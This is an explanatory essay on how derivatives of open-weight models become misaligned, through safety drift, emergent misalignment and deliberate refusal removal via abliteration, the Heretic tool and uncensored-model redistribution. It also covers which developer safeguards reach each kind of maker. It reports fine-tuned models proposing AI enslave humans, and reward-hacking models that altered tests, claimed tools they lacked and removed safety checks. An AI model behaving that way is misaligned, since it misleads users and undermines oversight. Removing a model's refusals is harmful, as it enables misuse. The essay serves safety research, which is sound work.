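# Accidental and deliberate misalignment in derivatives of open-weight models, and which developer measures reach each

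## Open-weight models, their derivatives and what the developer can still do

A large language model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training stops after trillions of words, and the resulting file is the finished product. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

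An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1. Many companies instead keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to it. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most developers release only the weights and keep the training data and code private. The organisation that trained a model and released its weights is the original developer. A model that somebody makes from those weights is a derivative.

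### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone, which it could do because every request went through servers it controlled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch.

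Developers cannot recall a released model, because copies sit on other people's disks. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a model's page, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has the file can upload it elsewhere. Similarly, a patch reaches only those who choose to install it. A few base models underlie a large share of applications, so one unrepaired flaw can appear in many products at once, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI. Developers also cannot monitor a model running on a private machine. They see neither the requests nor the answers, and they have no account to suspend.

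The developer also loses control over the safeguards that run alongside the model. Commercial services often check inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but whoever downloads them decides whether to use it.

### How people make derivatives

The developer can still influence what the released weights contain, and the best-known safeguard of this kind is refusal training. A model gains most of its knowledge, some of it dangerous, in pre-training, the long first stage on general text. In a later, much shorter stage, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests being politely refused, or rewards it for refusing, until refusal becomes the most likely reply to such requests. This training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. The tendency to refuse lies in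 the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so any procedure that changes the weights may weaken it.

Fine-tuning, one of several ways to make a derivative, is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. The maker freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them, ΔW, in the form of two thin matrices whose product is the correction. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two factors of width 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% of that. The maker can pass the correction around as a small separate file, known as an adapter, or add it in permanently:

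W_merged = W_base + ΔW

The 7-billion-parameter coding model in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) went through this addition after each round of training.

Merging needs no training. The maker takes two or more models with the same architecture, usually descendants of one base model, and averages their weights. The simplest recipe for two models is αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where the maker only has to choose α. This can be done on a home computer. According to *Model Merging* (2026), roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking, came from merging.

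In direct weight editing, the maker finds the directions in the weights that produce a behaviour and alters them, again without training. The important example is abliteration, which suppresses the internal signal that precedes a refusal.

Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to a coarser scale, typically from 16 bits to 4. This shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, small enough to fit on a laptop. People quantize a model to make it smaller, not to change its behavior, but the rounding slightly alters every weight, including those responsible for refusals. Tse and colleagues list quantization alongside fine-tuning, editing and merging as changes that a safeguard in the weights has to survive.

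### How many there are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. That total includes base models and unrelated uploads, though people sometimes quote it as the number of derivatives. The records include 191,072 links from a parent model to a fine-tuned child. One family tree, starting from IBM's granite-3.1, has 146 derivatives. The base model has 18 direct children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations, and only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Some other lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

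In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a newer and larger count. They retrieved 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026 and could place 685,139 of the models in a network that links derivatives to their parents. The network contains 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. Merges make up about 2% of it, even though they did so well on the leaderboard.

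These numbers need careful reading because most of the models are rarely downloaded and hardly matter in practice. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, fewer than half of those on the site, account for 97.6% of all downloads. Many of the other family trees start from small text classifiers or image generators that were never trained to refuse requests. The recorded links between models also depend on what uploaders choose to declare. *modelDNA* (2026), which proposes tracing descent from the weights, describes the record of which model was fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system".

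The counts exclude private derivatives. They therefore probably overrepresent models with their refusals removed, because people who make these often want to share them, while a company that adapts a model to its own confidential data has good reason to keep the result private. The counts also don't record what a derivative's maker intended.

### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose a hospital changes a model and the new version gives a dangerous drug dose. At least three different things may have happened.

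A derivative may comply with a harmful request that the original model would have declined, such as a question about how much of a drug would kill a person without raising suspicion. In such cases, the harm starts with the person who asks. When ordinary fine-tuning reduces refusals in this way without anyone intending it, the result is called safety drift.

In the second kind of case, the user makes an innocent request and the model gives a harmful response. For example, a patient asks what to take for a headache and gets advice that would injure them, or the model gives a false account of what it has done. Emergent misalignment, broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow and unrelated task, belongs to this kind.

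Alternatively, the model may have become worse at medicine and confused two drugs, as it now confuses dates and sums. In that case, it has lost capability, but no safeguard has failed.

A single answer from the model seldom shows which of these happened. Telling them apart takes three sets of questions: harmful requests, to see how often the model refuses; innocent requests, to see whether it produces harmful content unprompted; and ordinary tasks with known answers. A derivative can do badly on one set and well on the other two. A problem that one set measures can also distort the results of another. For example, a badly damaged model may stop refusing and produce only gibberish, and a test that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack will classify it as dangerous.

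The word "misalignment" is also ambiguous here. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the intentions may be those of developers, users or society at large. An uncensored model, whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, does what that person and its user want, but it is misaligned with respect to the original developer and perhaps to everyone else. A model that lies to its user, by contrast, is misaligned with respect to almost everyone.

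### The clinic and the hobbyist

Two hypothetical cases show the difference between accidental and deliberate misalignment. In the first, a clinic downloads an open-weight chat model and trains a LoRA adapter on 20,000 of its own consultation notes so that the model will draft letters in the clinic's style. The staff check the letters, find them good, and start using the model. After the training, the model also answers questions it used to refuse, such as how to poison someone, but the staff don't notice because they never ask it such questions.

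A hobbyist downloads the same file. He is tired of a model that refuses to write the murder scene in his novel, so he runs a published script that removes the refusals. He tests the modified model on a list of forbidden questions to check that it no longer refuses, then uploads it with "uncensored" in its name.

The two derivatives may score the same on a test of harmful requests, but the clinic's is accidental, because its maker did not intend the unsafe behaviour, and the hobbyist's is deliberate. Deliberate derivatives are not necessarily malicious, though they include hostile variants, which people train on purpose to do harm or to help commit crimes. Tse and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they class the erosion of safeguards by benign fine-tuning as an accident risk and the removal of safeguards as a misuse risk.

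The practical difference between the two makers is how they would respond to help. If the clinic learns that its adapter has weakened the refusals, it will want to know how to repair them, whereas the hobbyist will take the same news as confirmation that the script worked.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit a release into four tiers: ordinary users who never touch the weights, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with the means of a model developer. They stress that the tiers interact. One capable team can strip a model's safeguards and re-release it, and ordinary users then need only a download link. A measure that stops nine in ten hobbyists from modifying a model may therefore do little to prevent misuse if the tenth shares a modified version.

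### What the developer can do, and to whom

A developer measure is anything the original developer can do, before, at or after release, to affect how derivatives behave. Grouping these measures by what they act on is more useful than grouping them by timing. Some change what the maker of a derivative knows or has available, some change the maker's incentives, and others change the weights or who can get them.

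| Measure | When | Acts on | What it needs from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Before release | Weights | Nothing |
| Training the weights to resist tampering | Before release | Weights | Nothing |
| Staging, limiting or refusing the release of weights | Before release | Access to weights | Nothing |
| Guidance on safe fine-tuning, and documentation | At release | Knowledge | Reading it and acting on it |
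| A safety classifier alongside the weights | At release | Knowledge and tools | Running it |
| A behavioural-use licence, which forbids listed harmful uses | At release | Incentives | Some fear of the consequences |
| Takedown notices to hosting sites | After release | Incentives | A wish to stay online |
| A corrected version, or a repair tool | After release | Knowledge and tools | Switching to it or applying it |

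The last column shows why one measure can work on the clinic and fail on the hobbyist. It also shows the appeal of the measures in the first three rows, which don't require anyone's cooperation. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can at best make removing them onerous.

A common summary is that guidance, documentation and classifiers mostly help people who misalign a model by accident, and that licences and tamper resistance are the only measures aimed at people who do it deliberately. Each claim needs its own evidence.

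*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that add-on safeguards such as content filters remain useful against accidental harm and deliberate misuse by unsophisticated actors, even though anyone can trivially disable them.

The second half of the claim depends on the word "only". Tamper resistance here means that weights keep a safeguard, or continue to lack a dangerous ability, despite attempts to change them. Data filtering can produce that property, so it fits the claim. Withholding the weights altogether does not fit, and neither does a takedown notice based on a hosting site's own rules, yet both are plainly aimed at the deliberate maker. A measure can also be aimed at someone without reaching them. A licence prohibits what the hobbyist does, but he may never open the file. The claim would also be in trouble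 if tamper-resistant weights kept their refusals through the clinic's ordinary fine-tuning, because a measure meant for the hobbyist would then be protecting the clinic without its knowledge.

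## How well-meaning fine-tuning produces misalignment

Since 2023, researchers have reproduced safety drift, the effect that weakened the clinic model's refusals, in many models. Emergent misalignment is rarer. In most experiments it has required training data that is bad in some narrow way, and it is much less clear that a well-meaning maker would have such data.

### Safety drift

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, established the effect in Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers fine-tune. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection for teaching a model to discuss images. For Llama they used the officially recommended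 settings, and they went through each dataset once.

Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

| Harmless training data | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
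| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

A deliberate attack does far more damage. When the same team trained Llama on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate reached 80%. Harmless data removed only part of the safeguard, which was consistently weaker on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other topics. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the loss worse. Many makers of derivatives are short of memory and so tend to use small batches.

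Alpaca and Dolly contain thousands of varied requests that the assistant always fulfils, which may teach obedience in general. Narrower data, such as a clinic's notes, may also weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which training Llama-2 on grade-school mathematics problems had this effect.

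Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on samples of Alpaca, five passes each, then tested them on Qi and colleagues' harmful-request benchmark. They also measured the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
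|---|---|---|
| Llama, untouched | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama, 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama, 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, untouched | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, 100 examples, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 100 examples, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen, 5,000 examples, all weights | 57.9% | 50.6% |
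| Qwen, 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7% |

I'd put more weight on a less striking line of the table than on the jump to 75% after 100 harmless examples, which is the result people will quote.

 

Training every weight at these settings also badly damaged the models. Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples and scored close to chance after 5,000, so a maker who ran any ordinary test would have seen that something was wrong. The LoRA runs look more like what a clinic would do. With 100 examples, they did not weaken refusals. With 5,000, Llama kept most of its knowledge but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the harmful requests, while Qwen gave them to about one in eleven. Checking the model's everyday work would not have shown the maker which of these two outcomes it had.

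Extra refusal training beforehand helped only somewhat. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 more refusal examples, until it produced no unsafe answers on the benchmark. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still raised the share of unsafe answers to 59.6%.

The direction of this effect is well supported, but its size in any given derivative is hard to predict, so single figures like these are less reliable than they look. Fraser and colleagues repeated each of their fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B five times, changing only the random seed. Both models fulfilled more harmful requests after tuning than before, whichever dataset was used. But after four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of them, depending on the seed and the randomness of its answers. They also found that an answer counted as fulfilling a request wasn't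 always harmful. One model answered a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text.

### Why refusals wear away

Fine-tuning looks for a change to the weights, Δθ, that makes the new examples as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights, uᵢ for the user's message in example i, sᵢ for any standing instructions, and aᵢ for the answer the maker wants. Every term in the sum belongs to an example in the new dataset. If the dataset contains no harmful requests, no term gets worse when the model stops refusing them. An adjustment that improves the clinic's letters and happens to weaken refusals counts as pure gain.

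That argument applies equally to geography and arithmetic, which the clinic's notes don't reinforce either. Refusal seems to disappear sooner because refusal training is shallow. It mostly changes how the model responds to a request it already represents as harmful, and leaves that representation in place.

Guo and colleagues looked for this inside the fine-tuned Llama by comparing, at each layer, how strongly the model's internal state favoured words that open a refusal and words that open a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying now rose higher. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state very nearly determines the next word.

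In a simpler and more convincing test, researchers forced each answer to begin with an apology such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Unsafe answers dropped from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama with the most refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with only 256 extra safety examples. A few words could not have taught the models which requests are harmful, so they must have retained much of that knowledge.

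Filtering out the examples that conflict most with refusal did not make fine-tuning safe in tests by Guo and colleagues, though the choice of examples mattered to some degree. Some researchers have blamed the loss of refusal on a handful of unusual examples in otherwise harmless data, which happen to push the weights away from refusal. Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with refusal, and unsafe answers still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for a random 100. When they picked examples by a different method, one version of the model gave more unsafe answers after training on the low-conflict set than on the random one.

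Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and took the difference between its weights and the original ones as a "danger direction", V. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how far the weights had moved along that direction at each step t:

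p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V / ‖V‖⟩

The value rose steadily, while movement along a corresponding safety direction stayed near zero. The weights covered most of the distance early in training, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score fell below 1. A maker who checked refusals early in training could therefore be falsely reassured. "Danger" may not be the right name for the direction, because the harmful dataset and Dolly both train a model to answer whatever it receives, which may partly explain the overlap.

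The harm also depends on what the new data adds. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. Training on these did far less harm than training on the original answers. The model had little to learn from its own prose, so its weights presumably changed less. This is of limited help in practice, because people fine-tune a model to get something it does not already produce.

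### Emergent misalignment

Safety drift concerns answers to harmful requests, but *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) reported that fine-tuning can also lead to harmful answers to innocent requests. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes proposed that AI should enslave humans, or gave a bored user dangerous advice. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed a weaker effect, at around 5%.

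The control datasets make the result more convincing. Training on secure code produced no such behaviour, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user's message gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. Insecure code therefore produced the behaviour only when the assistant covertly gave it to users who had not asked for it.

The researchers also trained a jailbroken model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. It complied with such requests far more often than the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them, but it was much less likely to give a sinister answer to an innocent question.

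Models fine-tuned on insecure code often give muddled answers or reply in code, which makes this effect hard to study. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports, which made the effect stronger and cleaner. Models with as few as 14 billion weights reached 40% misalignment while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. The effect also appeared in a model with half a billion weights, and after a rank-1 LoRA correction to a single weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such a correction has 8,192 numbers.

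Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained the models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security and, for comparison, trained the same models on good answers from the same fields. Misalignment rates were between 17% and 35% after training on the harmful answers and never above 0.42%, or one answer in 240, after training on the good ones.

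Nevertheless, a change of data or model can easily prevent this misalignment. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two small open models on the medical, financial and sports datasets, each mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Only one of the six resulting models, a Qwen3-8B trained on the financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at 18%. In a wider set of twelve open models, only two showed the effect consistently.

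### A shared persona, and other explanations

The most developed explanation comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of features, here 2.1 million, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after training on bad advice and looked for features that had become more active. Then they tested whether those features did anything, by adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the model's internal state h:

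h′ = h + αd

One feature was named the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding the feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it mostly stopped such answers in models that had learned bad advice. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one.

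From this they infer the following sequence. In pre-training, a model has to predict text by all sorts of writers, so it acquires internal directions for different kinds of speaker, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning then presents 6,000 confident, wrong answers about car repair. Strengthening an existing direction for a malicious or mocking speaker makes all of those answers more likely at once, but it also makes the model more likely to express that speaker's views on robbery and world domination. The account fits Betley's security-class control rather well, because a teacher who supplies flawed code on request isn't malicious, so training on that data doesn't push the model towards a malicious speaker.

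Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Steering a single one in Gemma 3 27B produced misalignment in 62% of answers, more than any of their fine-tuning runs had. Features chosen at random did almost nothing. Yet the picture was less tidy than one shared persona would suggest. Only a fifth of their promising candidates caused misalignment, and the features that induced it best in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to cure it across all the training domains. Wang and colleagues also found several sarcastic personas besides the toxic one, and different bad datasets activated different mixtures. (Developers can use such directions to screen data or monitor training, but that is a matter for repair tools.)

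Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the later safety training and exposes the behavior of the underlying pre-trained model. To test something close to this, Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and trained it on the same bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. Since it had no refusal training to lose, this suggests that losing such training is not the main cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did find that the misaligned model tended to score badly on the same questions as a pre-trained model, but the average correlation was only about 0.3.

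Zhang and colleagues prefer to explain the spread without attributing a human-like character to the model. Training changes how a model responds to the prompts in the dataset, and the change carries over to unrelated prompts in proportion to how much of their internal representation they share with the dataset prompts. They measured moderate to high overlap between the changes on dataset prompts and those on unrelated prompts. They also tried several training schedules, hoping to produce a model that learned to give risky financial advice without becoming more broadly misaligned, but none produced a meaningfully better-behaved model for the same amount of learning. As they note, Soligo and colleagues had already argued that general misalignment is an easier and more stable solution for training than misalignment in one domain.

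These explanations are partly compatible, since a persona direction could be what the training and test prompts have in common, but they imply different precautions. If forgetting causes the misalignment, any heavy fine-tuning is risky, whereas if a persona causes it, the maker should mainly worry about data that reads as if a bad character wrote it.

### What a good-faith maker might hold

A software company that fine-tunes a model on its own repositories will almost certainly include some vulnerable code, but probably not enough to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers in varying proportions and saw only mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real public projects, and this did not reproduce the effect either. Those functions contained ordinary human mistakes and did not show an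 assistant giving a user deliberately insecure code.

Medical advice looks riskier, because making 25% of the answers subtly wrong was enough to cause misalignment. The clinic's notes, written by its own staff, should contain far fewer errors than that. A start-up that has a cheap model write 6,000 medical answers and checks none of them might get closer to 25%. A maker could also download a public dataset that someone else has poisoned, so that the poisoner causes the misalignment deliberately and the maker doesn't intend it.

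Reward-hacking traces, which are records of a model getting a high score by cheating the test, may be the easiest bad data to collect by accident. Suppose a team has a model attempt thousands of programming tasks, keeps every solution that passes, and trains its next model on them. Some of those solutions will have passed by altering the tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on traces like these, and the resulting model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But it was more likely to claim that it had used tools it did not have, to invent facts, and to remove safety checks that interfered with its task. Vetter and colleagues cite later reinforcement-learning studies in which flawed rewards did produce emergent misalignment.

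Other tests on human writing gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on naturally occurring wrong answers to mathematics questions and on defective questions and answers about many topics, along with good counterparts. Once they excluded training runs that had made the model noticeably incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1% for every human dataset, good or bad, and the toxic persona was hardly active. Vetter and colleagues collected web documents that strongly activated their misalignment features, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had made from the same content did. The form of an assistant's reply, or some quality of machine-written prose, appears to matter as much as the subject.

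Zhang and colleagues report the main exception. They took chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and paired each with either its highest-voted or its most downvoted answer. Both sets induced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers induced more. The result for the highest-voted answers is hard to reconcile with the persona account. The extra harm from the downvoted set may be emergent misalignment and the rest may be safety drift or clumsiness, especially since the tests included harmful requests as well as innocent ones.

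### Overfitting that looks like misalignment

The usual test can mistake other failures for misalignment. Researchers ask the model open-ended questions, and a second model grades each answer for alignment and coherence, normally with no information about the fine-tuning data. If a model trained only on pulp adventure stories is asked whether it is safe to go diving without lessons, it might reply with a swaggering tale in which lessons are for cowards. A grader would correctly mark this as reckless advice, but the model has only told a story where one doesn't belong. A model trained to write database queries might fail for a similar reason if it answers a distressed user with a query. A small model that gives wrong advice about electricity may simply lack the relevant knowledge.

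On this argument, "emergent" should cover only behaviour that the content and style of the training data do not explain, such as power-seeking after training on bad car advice. One remedy is to describe the training data to the grader and ask it to discount behaviour that simply carries over from that data. This lowers the measured rates of emergent misalignment, though the grader may also wrongly attribute some real cases to the training data.

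A GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues trained on harmless Python functions scored 2% misaligned and 8% incoherent. One answer scored as misaligned rightly ruled out water for a pan of burning oil but then suggested flour. That could hurt someone, but it reads more like confusion than malice. Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different effect from the one they had seen with synthetic bad advice. Misalignment scores also depend on the questions asked. Many studies use the eight questions that Betley and colleagues featured, and Zhang and colleagues found that this family of questions almost always drew the worst scores, so headline rates are a poor guide to how a derivative would treat an ordinary user.

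The objection does not undermine the central experiments. Vetter and colleagues' good and bad medical answers shared a subject and a format, so overfitting to medicine should have appeared after training on either set, but little or none did. The objection is much stronger against claims that a harmless dataset caused emergent misalignment, because there is often no matched control.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

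The experiments that showed safety drift closely resemble ordinary fine-tuning. They used public, harmless datasets and the same methods that makers of derivatives use, and researchers needed no trick to produce the effect. Derivatives like the clinic's are probably affected too, though nobody can say how many.

None of the studies above documents a derivative that someone made in good faith, put into use, and later found to be emergently misaligned. Audits of published fine-tunes do not yet show how often this happens, partly because of how the models were selected. The audit in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, included intentionally unsafe variants and favoured well-documented models. The lack of reported cases is not very reassuring, since most derivatives are private and few makers test their models with questions unrelated to the intended task.

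The closest thing to a natural case is a version of GPT-4o without refusal training, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations. It recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with everyday problems, though nobody had trained it to do that. Wang and colleagues think this was probably a side effect of training the model to answer every request. When they fine-tuned it on harmless human-written data, its misalignment score rose from 7% to as much as three times that, mostly because it gave more of the same kinds of answer. They don't know whether other slightly misaligned models behave this way. If others do, a well-meaning maker who starts from someone else's uncensored model could worsen its hidden faults with harmless data.

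## How uncensored and hostile variants are made and spread

A hobbyist who wants a model to write a murder scene removes its refusals on purpose, usually with an existing method. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and used the makers' descriptions to determine how almost all of them were made.

Some makers fine-tune a model on ordinary conversations after deleting those in which the assistant refuses or moralises. Others fine-tune on harmful material, such as malicious code or hate speech. Makers who don't fine-tune use abliteration, merge an uncensored model with one that is better at, say, reasoning, or compress an already uncensored model.

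Lin and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a sample of these models and to their parent models, and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase.

| Route | Models found | Parent answers | Derivative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% |

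Only fine-tuning and abliteration removed refusals. Merged and compressed models behaved much like the models they were made from, and compressed models make up three-quarters of the total, so most models counted as uncensored are copies of others. The count also includes models that nobody altered to remove safeguards. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary Mistral base model that never had safeguards.

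### Why removal is cheap

Abliteration rests on a discovery about how chat models refuse. While a model reads a prompt, its internal state at each layer is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average state on harmful instructions with the average on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, r. They then erased whatever part of each state x lay along it:

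x′ = x − (r · x) r

where r has length 1. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. The researchers tried this on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. Adding r had the opposite effect. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

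The two results support each other. Erasing r might have stopped the refusals by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding r makes a model refuse to discuss yoga.

A maker can build the same erasure permanently into the weights. This requires examples of harmful questions, but no harmful answers and no training run. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights at under $5. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites an earlier fine-tuning attack on a model of that size that cost just under $200. Scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within the margin of error for all but two of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

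Arditi and colleagues concluded that their method did not substantially change the risks of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already remove refusals. That seems right on cost alone. But abliteration was easier to turn into software that anyone can use, because it doesn't need the set of suitable answers or the well-executed training run that fine-tuning does.

In these tests, putting Meta's default safety instructions before each harmful request reduced the edited Llama-2 7B's compliance rate from 79.9% to 22.6%. But a person who runs the model at home can leave the instructions out.

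Later work has complicated the single-direction account of refusal without making refusal harder to remove. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for declining to help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from safety objections to plain inability, and found a distinct direction for each, along with a shared core. Arditi and colleagues had themselves called their result an existence proof and acknowledged that r might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, though this makes little difference to a hobbyist as long as erasing r works.

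### Heretic and the supply chain

For more than a year, abliteration required someone who could work with a model's internals. In late 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that fully automates the process. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that it had used Heretic to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Irish Times ran the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

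*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most complete survey of the supply of these models. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers released about 89 a month before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. During those four and a half months, the number of accounts that had ever produced one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

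Heretic produced a little over half of the new originals, so it explains only part of the jump. People made about 150 a month in other ways, well above the old average. That average covers 22 months in which output may already have been climbing. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. 10a Labs' figures imply only about 800 Heretic originals by early March, so he may have been counting copies, or output may have risen steeply that spring.

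Full-size uncensored originals are hard to run on home computers, so other people compress them and upload the results. 10a Labs counted 8,164 of these compressed copies, or 2.4 per original. They are unevenly spread, and one prolific producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The largest takes requests from the public. The owner of another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and uncensored models are incidental to that work.

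Someone who only redistributes a model stripped of its refusals fits neither the clinic nor the hobbyist case. He did not remove the refusals and may not care whether they are there, but he helps keep the stripped model available. If the original disappears, the copies remain on other accounts and sites, which is why 10a Labs describe redistribution as the reason the supply persists.

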